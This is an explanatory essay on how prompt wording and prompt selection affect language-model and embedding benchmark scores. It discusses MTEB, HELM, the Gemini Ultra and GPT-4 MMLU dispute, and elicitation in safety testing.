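Academic papers normally include the full prompts behind their results, so a reviewer can look for signs that someone adjusted them too much. Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, gives an example where this check fails. He reworded one prompt until OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten tasks from Miconic, a standard planning problem about carrying passengers in a lift. Then he worked in the opposite direction until he had a prompt with which the model solved only 30%.

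One of the prompts begins "You're an AI planner". It tells the model to think through the plan step by step and then output only the list of actions, and it includes an example of the format. The other begins "Imagine you are narrating a story" and asks the model to describe the actions as they unfold before summarising the plan. The story prompt scored 80% and the planner prompt 30%. Both look like something a researcher might write on a first attempt, and Silver says that as a reviewer he could not have told how much either had been adjusted.

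With only ten tasks, the gap of 50 points is the difference between solving eight and solving three, and Silver chose both prompts for their scores on those same tasks. Suppose every wording he tried had a true success rate of 55%. Scores on ten tasks would still have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the best and worst of ten wordings would be nearly 50 points apart on average if their results were independent. Results on the same tasks are usually correlated, so luck alone would probably produce a smaller gap. But Silver doesn't report how many wordings he tried, and the two prompts might score much closer together on another hundred tasks. His example is better evidence that readers can't spot a selected prompt than that wording changes this model's planning ability by 50 points.

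Silver also thinks prompts make an old problem worse. Machine-learning researchers have long adjusted numerical settings after seeing test results, but the number of settings was limited. They can change a prompt in many more ways, such as by adding examples, switching languages, or altering its length or punctuation. Silver describes the usual process as "a little tweak here today, a little rephrasing there next week". His first proposed remedy is to keep the test items out of that process.

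### Who has the most reason to search

Competition gives developers a reason to keep going after the obvious problems with a prompt are fixed. Qiu and colleagues analyse this kind of incentive with a mathematical model of a machine-learning contest. Each contestant divides their effort between creative work, such as designing a new method, and mechanistic work, such as trying many settings or running standard tools. The expected score is

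f(a, θ) + g(b)

where a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort and θ is the contestant's ability. Greater ability makes creative effort more productive but has no influence on the return from mechanistic effort. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, and the cost to the contestant depends on their total. The organiser sees only the score but wants the creative work, because that is the part that will help with future problems.

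Qiu and colleagues separate hacking from ordinary tuning by comparing each contestant with the same person working on the same task without prizes. A contestant is hacking if the contest leads them to do more mechanistic work but no more creative work. Tuning they would have done anyway does not count. A revised version of the paper calls this kind of hacking "performance manipulation".

In the model, only the weaker contestants hack. Prizes make everyone aim for a higher score. An extra hour of tuning raises a weaker contestant's score more than an extra hour of creative work, so weaker contestants put all their additional effort into tuning. More able contestants may also tune more, but they do more creative work too.

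Steeper prizes, with bigger gaps between one rank and the next, reduce the number of hackers. They push everyone towards higher scores, and because the returns from tuning diminish, at some point even a fairly weak contestant gains more from trying something new. The weakest contestants still rely on tuning alone, and do more of it than before. The result applies to contests with different prizes, not to those with no prizes, where nobody hacks by definition.

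If prompt search counts as mechanistic effort, the contest model suggests that developers with weaker language models have more reason to do it. In the revised version, once AI tools make mechanistic effort productive enough, contestants of every ability do nothing else, and their scores no longer show who is more able. Automatic prompt optimisers could move prompt search towards that point. The assumption that mechanistic effort is worthless to the organiser fits prompts less well, because users can benefit from a wording that is really better.

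Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on 28 machine-learning contests on Kaggle. They used language models to label the techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants had shared publicly. The average script had 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Within the same contest, contestants whom Kaggle ranks as experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than the others, with no detectable difference in mechanistic ones.

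These results agree with the assumption that able people do more creative work, but they are weaker evidence about hacking. Nobody observed the same contestants working without prizes, so the data can't show that competition led the weaker ones to tune more. The comparisons within contests can't test the effect of steeper prizes either. The labels are also uncertain, since a recheck with a stronger language model confirmed only 63% of the techniques that the first model had labelled creative. Contestants shared their code for only about 3% of entries, so the shared scripts may not be typical.

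The contests ran between 2010 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the study doesn't measure prompt choice. Kaggle also limits what tuning can achieve by giving participants feedback on only part of the test data during a contest, typically 70%, and using the rest for the final ranking. By contrast, an MTEB contributor can see the final score on every test item before submitting.

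## The view that a best-prompt score overstates a model

Critics of best-prompt scores argue that people use leaderboards to predict how well a model will work for them. Someone who reads that a model sorts bank customers' messages with 75.6% accuracy will expect roughly that accuracy on similar messages, with any sensible instruction they write. The score from a typical prompt predicts that person's results better than the best score from several prompts.

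Readers can copy the winning prompt, but it often won't fit their own work. KaLM's best prompt for the Amazon reviews names the shop and the kind of statement to look for. A company that wants to sort its support emails by urgency has to write a different prompt, and it can't choose the wording as well without labelled emails to test it on. Critics therefore want the score to reflect the prompts such a company's staff would plausibly write.

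Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from doctors for a range of tasks on clinical text and used them to test seven language models, because "clinicians are unlikely to be experienced prompt engineers". A hospital choosing a model would learn more from those results than from a score obtained with a prompt no doctor would write.

Best-prompt scores also distort comparisons between models. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that the choice of paraphrase affected both the models' individual scores and how they compared with each other. On embedding leaderboards the gaps are often small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, give Qwen3-Embedding-4B a mean score of 74.60 on the English edition of MTEB and Google's Gemini Embedding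 73.30. Ten extra points on six of the benchmark's 41 datasets would more than close that gap.

### The study by Kostiuk and Enevoldsen

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen provide the most direct evidence for the critics. They tested six open-weight models, three multilingual (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and a small KaLM model) and three English (the small, base and large BGE models). All six have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models near the top of the leaderboard.

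Of the eleven tasks, three test retrieval, three classification, two clustering and three sentence similarity. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used only the English items so that they could include BGE. For each task, three language models each wrote 15 prompts from the task's name, description and language. Removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 prompts per task, averaging about eight words.

The first version of the paper used 15 prompts per task. The larger set of 40 gives a steadier estimate of the typical-prompt score, but the best-prompt gains in the two versions aren't directly comparable, because the expected gain grows with the number of prompts. By the earlier formula, the best of 40 prompts is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 15 is about 1.74 above it.

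One author checked 100 of the generated prompts for relevance and natural wording and accepted all of them, including "Similarity score request, eng, SemEval STS 2014:", which few people would type. The authors also wrote ten prompts per task and tried them on the BGE models. In most cases the scores were distributed much like those from the generated prompts. They didn't repeat this comparison for the three multilingual models.

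### How much the wording mattered

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured prompt sensitivity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts divided by their mean. Each model's median coefficient was about 2% to 6%. For a model that averages 70%, that is a standard deviation of 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points. The three-point spread in the earlier example is therefore realistic, although some of the measured spread is due to chance. For some combinations of a BGE model and a task, the coefficient reached 30% to 45%.

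The table shows some of the highest and lowest scores, including those from the default prompts. Each task has its own measure, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model and task | Highest | Lowest | Position of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-small, finding arguments on controversial questions (Touché) | 0.576 | 0.009 | Highest |
| bge-large, finding evidence about factual claims (FEVER) | 0.873 | 0.309 | Highest |
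| Qwen3, sentence similarity (STS14) | 0.871 | 0.692 | Highest |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct, sentiment of tweets | 0.645 | 0.485 | In between |
| bge-base, sentiment of tweets | 0.518 | 0.417 | Lowest |
| bge-base, similarity of news articles (STS22) | 0.678 | 0.466 | Lowest |

The Touché result supports the critics' point about forecasts. A user who relied on bge-small's score of 0.576 and then wrote a prompt that happened to work badly could get a search engine that finds almost nothing relevant. But the default prompt beat every generated one, so BGE's developer would have gained nothing by searching through them, and the result is not evidence of prompt hacking.

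High prompt sensitivity therefore gives a developer much room to raise a score only when other prompts score above the default. On STS14 and STS15, two sentence-similarity tasks, the default beat all the generated prompts for all six models. But on the tweets, bge-base could have gained ten points from a better prompt.

### What prompt choice did to the rankings

With default prompts, KaLM and Qwen3 take the first two places, multilingual-e5-large-instruct comes third, and the BGE models take the bottom three. A single MTEB contributor could change this order by choosing better prompts for one model. In the test described earlier, bge-large rose from fifth place to third that way.

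That rise is less certain than it sounds. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the ranking 1,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the tasks and prompts with replacement. With its best prompts, bge-large had an average rank of 3.9, still behind multilingual-e5-large-instruct at 3.1. Its average rank before switching to those prompts was about fourth, not fifth. Each sample leaves out roughly a third of the prompts, sometimes including the best one. This would weaken the effect of choosing the best prompt, but it can't explain the different starting rank. KaLM, Qwen3 and multilingual-e5-large-instruct kept the same average ranks when they switched to their own best prompts.

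Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tried a much harsher comparison, in which one model gets its best prompts and all the others get their worst. Every model can then reach first place, including bge-small. On STS14, for example, bge-small scores 0.818 and comes last of the six models when all use default prompts. The default is also its best prompt, so its score stays the same. But with their worst prompts the other models score between 0.582 and 0.781, which moves bge-small to first.

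No MTEB contributor can choose prompts for other people's models, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this result an upper bound on how far prompt selection can move a ranking. They say it corresponds to a selective write-up in which one party controls all the prompts. A company's launch announcement could come close if the company tests its competitors' models itself. Even without looking for bad prompts, the company would push the ranking in the same direction by tuning the prompt for its own model and using a careless one for the others.

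Kostiuk and Enevoldsen concluded from the recalculated rankings that most of the instability comes from the prompts given to competing models. On MTEB, contributors choose prompts only for their own models, so the risk is smaller than the headline result suggests. It is probably greatest among models already close together.

### Inflated and deflated scores

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's one example of prompt inflation is Qwen3's published score on MIRACL, a task of finding Wikipedia passages that answer a question. That score is near the top of the scores from the generated prompts. Their three examples of prompt deflation are the tweets, the Amazon reviews and the news articles, where the BGE models' published scores are near the bottom.

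The BGE scores may be low for a reason other than prompt wording. All three datasets are multilingual, and these BGE models are English-only. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran their own prompts only on the English items, but they don't say which languages the published scores cover. If those scores average over all the languages, BGE would do badly with any prompt.

The developer's own results suggest that the default prompt lowered bge-base's score on the English news articles. BAAI, the Beijing institute that makes BGE, published separate English scores, which PaddleNLP, a Chinese software library, reproduces in its documentation. BAAI's score on the news articles was 0.659, while Kostiuk and Enevoldsen list 0.466 for the default prompt and 0.678 for their best prompt. On STS14 and STS15, which contain only English, BAAI's scores of 0.823 and 0.880 match theirs exactly. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen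 used a revised edition of the news dataset, but the revision alone seems unlikely to have taken 19 points off the score.

Averaging over languages could also make Qwen3's MIRACL score look inflated, because multilingual models often do worse on the benchmark's English questions than on the others. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced e5-mistral-7b-instruct, reports that the model scores 0.573 in English and 0.629 on average over 16 languages. An earlier multilingual model, mE5-large, scores 0.529 and 0.665. A published average would therefore tend to look high next to scores from prompts tested in English, even if the default prompt were ordinary.

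This explanation is an inference from a few matching and mismatching numbers, and it could be checked against the scores for each language in MTEB's public results. If it is right, all four named examples compare scores on different test items. It would also account for part of bge-large's rise in the rankings, because using its best prompts would have replaced low all-language scores with higher English ones. The differences among the generated prompts would still be valid, since Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran all of those on the same English items.

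### Why most published scores are above the median

For most of the models, the published scores tend to be above the median for the generated prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen interpret this as a systematic gap between the published score and the score people should expect from plausible prompts.

Half of all plausible prompts score above the median, so it is unremarkable for a default prompt to do so. Eleven tasks is also a small sample. If each default were drawn at random from the plausible prompts, a model would be above the median on eight or more of the eleven tasks about 11% of the time. Lopsided results are more likely than that calculation implies because some of the tasks are similar, and a wording that suits one sentence-similarity task will probably suit the others.

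Even if the pattern is real, the default prompts in this study don't look like they were selected for high scores. Qwen3, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and KaLM come from three teams, yet their default prompts have the same wording on all eleven tasks, apart from an occasional full stop. If each team had searched for the wording that best suited its own model, they would be unlikely to have all chosen the same sentences.

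On eight of the eleven tasks, the shared wording already appears in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, whose instructions were written by hand about a year and a half before Qwen3-Embedding came out. The wording may have been picked from several versions, but it couldn't have been picked to suit a model that didn't exist yet. Reusing such instructions is common. For example, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), a study of how far embedding vectors can be shortened, also takes its instructions from earlier papers. On the other three tasks, the shared defaults are "Retrieve text based on user query." and "Classify user passages.", which look like general-purpose fallbacks.

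BGE's single search instruction looks even less like the result of searching for the best prompt for each task. If the published scores came from the defaults that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen list, these developers probably didn't get them by prompt hacking.

A default prompt that appeared in a model's training may beat an unfamiliar paraphrase with the same meaning. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding on examples that each contain an instruction, a query, a relevant document and several irrelevant ones. The model reads the instruction and query as one text, so it learns to produce useful vectors for the wordings it has seen. The default for MIRACL, "Given a question, retrieve Wikipedia passages that answer the question", is word for word one of e5-mistral-7b-instruct's training instructions. If Qwen3-Embedding's training included it too, a high score on MIRACL would be unsurprising.

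A critic could reply that a score obtained with a familiar prompt still overstates how well the model will do with a user's own prompt. This is a fair objection to the score, but it applies to any model trained with fixed instructions, even if its developer tested only one prompt and reported the result.

The generated prompts may also be worse than those a careful user would write. One prompt for grouping Stack Exchange titles, Qwen3's worst on that task, begins "eng text for clustering of 25 sets" and goes on to give the number of classes and sentences in each set. These details describe the dataset and give no information about the topic of an individual title. If many of the prompts have flaws like this, their median is too low a standard, and a merely competent default will exceed it. The manual check doesn't rule this out, because it used broad categories and rejected nothing. Nor does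 the comparison with human-written prompts rule it out for Qwen3, KaLM or multilingual-e5-large-instruct, because it covered only BGE.

The deflated BGE scores are also hard to explain if the developer searched thoroughly for the best prompt. If the published score for the tweets really came from English items with the search instruction, bge-base scored ten points lower than it did with another short prompt. A developer trying to maximise the score would probably have found some of that gain. On the model's documentation page, *bge base en v1.5*, BAAI explains that the instruction is for search queries and that other tasks need none, so putting it in front of every tweet would go against BAAI's own advice.

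### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be a dated log of every prompt a developer ran on each task, including the ones they dropped, with each prompt's score. For Qwen3 on MIRACL, a log might show that the team tested twelve wordings and kept the highest-scoring one, which would be prompt hacking if they published only its score. It might instead show that they took the sentence from the 2024 paper, used it in training and tested no other wording. The published score would be the same in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from it which had happened.

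The log would have to begin before the first benchmark run and include partial runs, because a team might test twenty prompts on a few hundred items and only two on the full task. It should also record the training instructions, the dataset edition and the languages tested. The history of MTEB's public code shows when a contributor added or changed a prompt, but it doesn't include the runs that led to the change.

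Even with a complete log, readers couldn't tell whether the generated prompts were unusually poor. To find out, someone would need to collect prompts from people who use embedding models in their work, much as Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues collected prompts from doctors. If the default still beat most of those prompts, critics would have good evidence that the published score is higher than ordinary users should expect, regardless of how the developer chose the default.

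Nobody knows how common prompt hacking is, even among the developers of the six models that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested. The two researchers recommend testing models with several prompts, and their evidence supports this whether or not anyone has been picking the prompt that scores best.

The practice could easily be widespread without leaving much trace. BAAI advises users who are unsure whether to add the search instruction to try both ways and keep whichever works better for their task. This is sensible advice for someone building a search engine, but a developer who follows it on the benchmark's test items and publishes only the better score is prompt hacking under the strict definition.

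## The view that a model should be judged at its best prompt

The defence of best-prompt scores starts from the same idea as BAAI's advice to try a model both ways and keep whatever works. People who build something on a model usually rewrite a prompt that performs badly. If they will end up with a good prompt, the model's score with a careless one is a poor guide to the results they will get.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen accept part of this view. They note that trying a few prompts can gain up to ten points "at essentially no cost", which can be an asset in practice, but they leave open how many prompts are worth trying. The quoted claim holds only for someone who already has labelled examples to compare the prompts on.

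Copying a published prompt takes even less work. Once a developer releases the wording with the model, anyone with a similar task can use it without testing anything. A general wording such as BGE's search instruction would suit most English search engines, so the critics' objection that a copied prompt often won't fit applies less to it.

Defenders also point out that a score can be too low. Suppose two companies are choosing between models A and B. Model A averages 72% over plausible prompts, and rewording has little effect on it (s = 1 in the earlier notation). Model B averages 70%, but rewording affects it more (s = 3). The first company will test ten prompts on 500 labelled items of its own and keep the best. By the earlier formula, it can expect about 73.1% from A and 74.4% from B on new items, so it should choose B. The second company will write one prompt and use it unchanged, so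 it should choose A. A leaderboard of typical-prompt scores would therefore mislead the first company, and a leaderboard of best-prompt scores would mislead the second.

### Why the same prompt for everyone may not be fair

Giving every model the same prompt may unintentionally favor some of them, as MTEB's maintainers found with BGE.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside organisations that test models. The document advises marking answers the same way for every model, but whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. If evaluators want to know what a model is capable of, they learn little from a prompt that works badly on that model, and they may need a different one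 for each model. The document also advises that a test of a model's usefulness to customers should resemble the way customers will use it, so it doesn't support best-prompt scores for every purpose.

An older argument supports keeping prompts simple and uniform. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a widely used testing framework from Stanford, used generic prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing a special phrase is a defect in the model, and a best-prompt score hides it. That view seems right for a model meant for the general public. The defect matters less to a company whose engineers will write the phrase once and add it to every request.

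### What happens when every model gets a better prompt

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how much HELM's results depend on its prompts. They ran six language models on seven benchmarks, three of them general (mathematics, graduate-level science and mixed reasoning) and four medical. Each model took each benchmark with five prompting methods:

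- HELM's standard prompt, which contains no worked examples and doesn't ask for reasoning.
- The same instruction in the format used by DSPy, a software framework for building and optimising prompts.
- The DSPy format plus a request to reason step by step before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting.
- BFRS, an optimiser that keeps the request for reasoning and adds up to three worked examples, after trying 16 random combinations of them.
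- MIPROv2, an optimiser that also rewrites the instruction.

Neither optimiser had access to the test questions. Both took their worked examples from training questions and compared candidate prompts on a separate validation set of at most 100 questions. HELM then marked all the final answers in the same way. The test scores are therefore free of the winner's curse from each optimiser's search, unlike the best scores in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's study.

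The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over the seven benchmarks. The second column shows the average for the six models, and the other columns show three of those models individually.

| Prompting method | All six models | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5 | 70.9 | 64.8 | 47.8 |
| DSPy format | 61.4 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 49.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 59.0 |
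| BFRS | 66.5 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 60.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Highest for each model | 66.6 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 60.4 |

The average model scores about 6 percentage points higher with its best prompting method than with HELM's standard prompt. Most of that gain comes from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raises the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two optimisers average 66.3%, so searching for a better prompt adds almost nothing more.

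The exception is o3 Mini, the only one of the six that Aali and colleagues class as a reasoning model. Such models work through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt tells them to, and the request for reasoning did not help o3 Mini. HELM's standard prompt therefore gave it an accidental advantage, because the other models did not reason without the request. Its average lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 6.1 points with the standard prompt and 3.3 points when every model received the request. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, o3 Mini led by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. When the prompt requested step-by-step reasoning, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%.

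This is good evidence that a fixed prompt can mislead. It is weaker evidence for searching through wordings, because asking for reasoning changes what the model does before it answers, and one obvious request produced nearly all of the gain. The choice of wording may matter less once the model is reasoning. Aali and colleagues tested this on MedCalc-Bench by comparing three prompts that asked for reasoning with three that didn't. When the prompts asked for reasoning, Qwen3 4B's average score rose from 8.7% to 21.7%, and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three prompts per group are too few to be conclusive.

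The result doesn't carry over to MTEB, because embedding models don't write out reasoning. It may also be out of date for language models. The newest of the six models came out in August 2025, and frontier models now commonly reason without being asked, so they would probably gain less from a prompt that asks them to, as o3 Mini did.

### How much of the gain comes from picking the winner

The table's last row has a flaw that the other rows don't. It takes each model's highest of five test scores, so it uses the test questions to choose among the methods, even though the optimisers chose their prompts without them.

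Choosing the highest score for each model gives an average of 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when every model gets the BFRS prompt, so the selection adds only about 0.1 points to a gain of 6. Picking BFRS afterwards also involves a little hindsight, because it has the highest average of the five methods. But plain step-by-step reasoning, which involves no search, scores less than half a point below the last row.

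The comparison of rankings uses each model's best method on each benchmark separately, which raises scores by about 0.8 points on average compared with using BFRS for every model. Aali and colleagues report that rankings change on five of the seven benchmarks when each model has its best prompt. Rankings change on the same five when every model uses BFRS, so the changes didn't result from selecting each model's best method.

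Those changes in ranking range from large to very small. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, BFRS raises Qwen3 4B's score from 80.2% to 91.9% and moves it from last place to second. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the only change is that Llama 3.3 70B passes GPT-4o.

Whether one model overtakes another can depend on which prompting methods are selected, even when the overall pattern doesn't. Aali and colleagues list Claude overtaking o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench, 35.3% to 34.7%, as one of the ranking changes. Claude's score comes from step-by-step reasoning and o3 Mini's from BFRS. If both use BFRS, o3 Mini stays ahead, 34.7% to 34.1%. Either gap is six answers on 1,000 patients' notes, so the two models are best regarded as tied. Whichever of these methods one picks, o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappears.

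In the same paper, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with the plain DSPy format and 78.8% with a prompt optimised by MIPROv2. Aali and colleagues compare the higher score with HELM's published scores for much larger models, including 78.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81.7% for GPT-4o, to illustrate how competitive a small model can appear. Nobody had optimised the prompts for the larger models, so the comparison can't show how close the small model really is to them.

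### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

The best-known dispute of this kind dates from December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gave the largest model, Gemini Ultra, a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. That made it the first model to exceed the benchmark's estimate for human experts, 89.8%. The report compared Ultra's score with a previous best of 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.

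GPT-4 earned its score by answering each question once, after seeing five worked examples, while Gemini Ultra produced 32 chains of reasoning per question. If enough of the 32 agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model gave its most likely answer without any written reasoning. Google called this method uncertainty-routed chain of thought and set the required level of agreement using validation questions separate from the test.

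Google did publish the like-for-like figures. Its main results table shows both models with five examples, and an appendix compares three further methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer without written reasoning (appendix) | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of reasoning, most common answer | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains of reasoning, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

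GPT-4 leads in the first three rows and Gemini Ultra only in the last. With about 14,000 test questions, the standard error of a score near 90% is roughly a quarter of a point, so Gemini Ultra's five-point gain from the fallback wasn't luck. The fallback helps when a model's reasoned and immediate answers are wrong on different questions and disagreement among the 32 chains is a good sign of failed reasoning. Both seem to have been true of Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 gained nothing, perhaps because its best threshold hardly ever triggered the fallback.

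Someone who thinks a model should be judged at its best would say that Google was right to report 90.0%, since Gemini Ultra could reach that score and GPT-4, tested with the same methods, could not. The weak point of this argument is that Google, Gemini's developer, chose the four methods tried on both models, and they might not have included one that suited GPT-4 as well as the fallback suited Gemini Ultra.

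Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, supplied one later that month. As *Steering at the Frontier* describes, its researchers applied Medprompt, a method they had developed for medical questions. Medprompt picks worked examples to suit each question, asks for reasoning and combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. The researchers then added answers from simpler prompts, much as Google had done, and reached 90.10%. They wrote that the work, which covered several benchmarks, had taken "just a couple of days".

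Microsoft announced GPT-4's score as the highest ever achieved on the full MMLU. It beat Google's figure for Gemini Ultra by 0.06 points, or eight or nine questions. The researchers had kept extending their method until GPT-4 passed Gemini Ultra, and Microsoft's post didn't mention whether they kept the test questions out of that process. No one had tried the extended method on Gemini Ultra. The result shows that GPT-4 could do about as well as Gemini Ultra with comparable effort, but their order at 90% doesn't show which model is better.

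The rest of Microsoft's comparison shows that a label such as "zero-shot" (meaning no worked examples) specifies little about how a model was tested. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Google's table lists GPT-4 at 67.0% and Microsoft's lists it at 87.8%, both with zero-shot prompting. Wording may account for some of the gap, but the model had probably changed as well, because Google took its figure from an earlier publication and Microsoft used the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

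Both companies described their methods, and Google printed the unfavourable comparisons, so neither was prompt hacking. Even so, few customers would have seen 90% in ordinary use. Reproducing Google's score required running the model 32 times per question. Microsoft's extended method needed confidence scores from GPT-4 that OpenAI's public interface didn't yet provide, so the argument that users can copy a published method wasn't true of it at first.

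Prompting methods also become outdated. *From Medprompt to o1*, a 2024 follow-up by Microsoft researchers, studied OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Even without special prompting, o1-preview largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding worked examples made it worse. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Microsoft reports 96.0% for o1-preview and 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. Using Medprompt's worked examples for every model would have put o1-preview at a disadvantage.

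### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The case for judging a model at its best prompt is strongest when a test is meant to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm. A person planning a cyberattack can try many prompts and needs only one to work. If testers stop at an ordinary prompt and the model fails, they may conclude that it is safe even though a better prompt might have worked.

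Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for drawing out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) states that identifying dangerous capabilities means testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Besides improving the prompt, testers can give the model tools such as a command line, generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. According to the Institute, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold would.

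The AI Security Institute's 2026 post *More compute, more capability* gives a concrete case, although it concerns how long testers let a model work, not how they word the prompt. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a tester who set a lower limit would have recorded a failure for every model. The Institute therefore treats a score that is still rising when the test ends as a lower bound on what the model can do.

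This reasoning about safety tests does not apply directly to leaderboards. An overestimate in a safety test leads to unnecessary precautions, whereas on a leaderboard it leads customers to choose the wrong model and benefits the developer who reported it. The incentives are also reversed, because a developer who wants permission to release a model would prefer a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities and could get one by choosing a bad prompt.

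Safety testers don't always want to measure a model's maximum ability either. The International Network defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to whatever level the test is meant to measure. The AI Security Institute also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill and money could achieve, and a novice wouldn't find the best prompt.

Even evaluators who want a model's maximum score tune the prompt on different items from those used for the final score. The International Network calls tuning a prompt on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the items into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and recording every setting tried, including the discarded ones. The split makes the final score less precise. A 500-item benchmark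 would keep only 100 to 150 items for it, and at 70% accuracy the standard error would rise from 2.05 points to around 4. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needn't use so much of its data for tuning.

### When the defence works

A best-prompt score can support a fair comparison if every model gets the same prompt search, the developer discloses it, and nobody uses the test items to choose the prompt. The cases above meet these conditions to different degrees.

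| Result | Same search for every model | Disclosed | Chosen without the test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aali and colleagues, BFRS for all models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aali and colleagues, highest of five methods | Yes | Yes | No, but the effect is about 0.1 points |
| Google, Gemini Ultra 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3% | Same methods, picked by Gemini's developer | Yes | Yes for the threshold, not stated for the choice of method |
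| Microsoft, GPT-4 90.10% and Gemini Ultra 90.04% | No | Yes | Not stated |
| An MTEB contributor's best prompt | No | The prompt, but not the search | No |

The MTEB contributor does worst, although the contributor may have followed every rule.

Keeping the test items out of the search removes the luck from the score, but a developer who tries more prompts still has an unfair advantage. Suppose two developers have identical models with s = 3, and one tries ten prompts while the other tries forty, both on a separate set of 500 items. On new items, the model with forty prompts will score about 1.8 points higher on average. Aali and colleagues warn that their own findings could encourage leaderboard gaming unless there are safeguards such as standardised prompts or a requirement that developers report how much they searched.

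Giving every model the same number of prompts may not be enough either, because a developer knows which wordings appeared in its own model's training and can write ten good candidates, while an outsider would have to guess. Running one automatic optimiser on every model, as Aali and colleagues did, removes that advantage, and their most expensive optimisation run cost less than $10. The optimiser may still suit some models better than others. On the mixed-reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 raised Claude's score from 76.3% to 80.6% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 64.7% to 56.5%. Asking Llama for step-by-step reasoning would have produced 68.5%.

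A model's "best prompt" is the best one that somebody found with a particular method and amount of effort. A published best-prompt score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with the ideal wording, provided luck hasn't inflated the score. Defenders of this view can accept that and still prefer it to a score from a prompt that nobody tried to improve. But they can't use it to rank two models without knowing how hard each developer searched for a good prompt.

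## The view that differences between prompts come mostly from grading

Some researchers think that current language models give much the same answers however a prompt is worded, and that most reported differences between prompts arise because grading programs fail to recognise correct answers. If they are right, better grading would bring the scores for different prompts close together. Developers would then gain little by searching for the best prompt, and it would matter much less how hard each one searched.

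### The early measurements

Two studies of older models did much to establish that prompts matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of each prompt but not its words. A prompt laid out as "Passage: … Answer: …" might lose its colons, gain a line break or switch to capitals. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. On one task, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

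Even in that study, the size of the effect depended on the grading method. One method checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, so "The answer is B" would fail if the expected answer was "B". With this method, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points, but only 11% did when grading compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks. For 25 of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote an average of about 200 versions per task, and the team removed any that didn't fit the task. People wrote 7 to 12 versions for each of the other 14 tasks. The experiment produced about 6.5 million answers.

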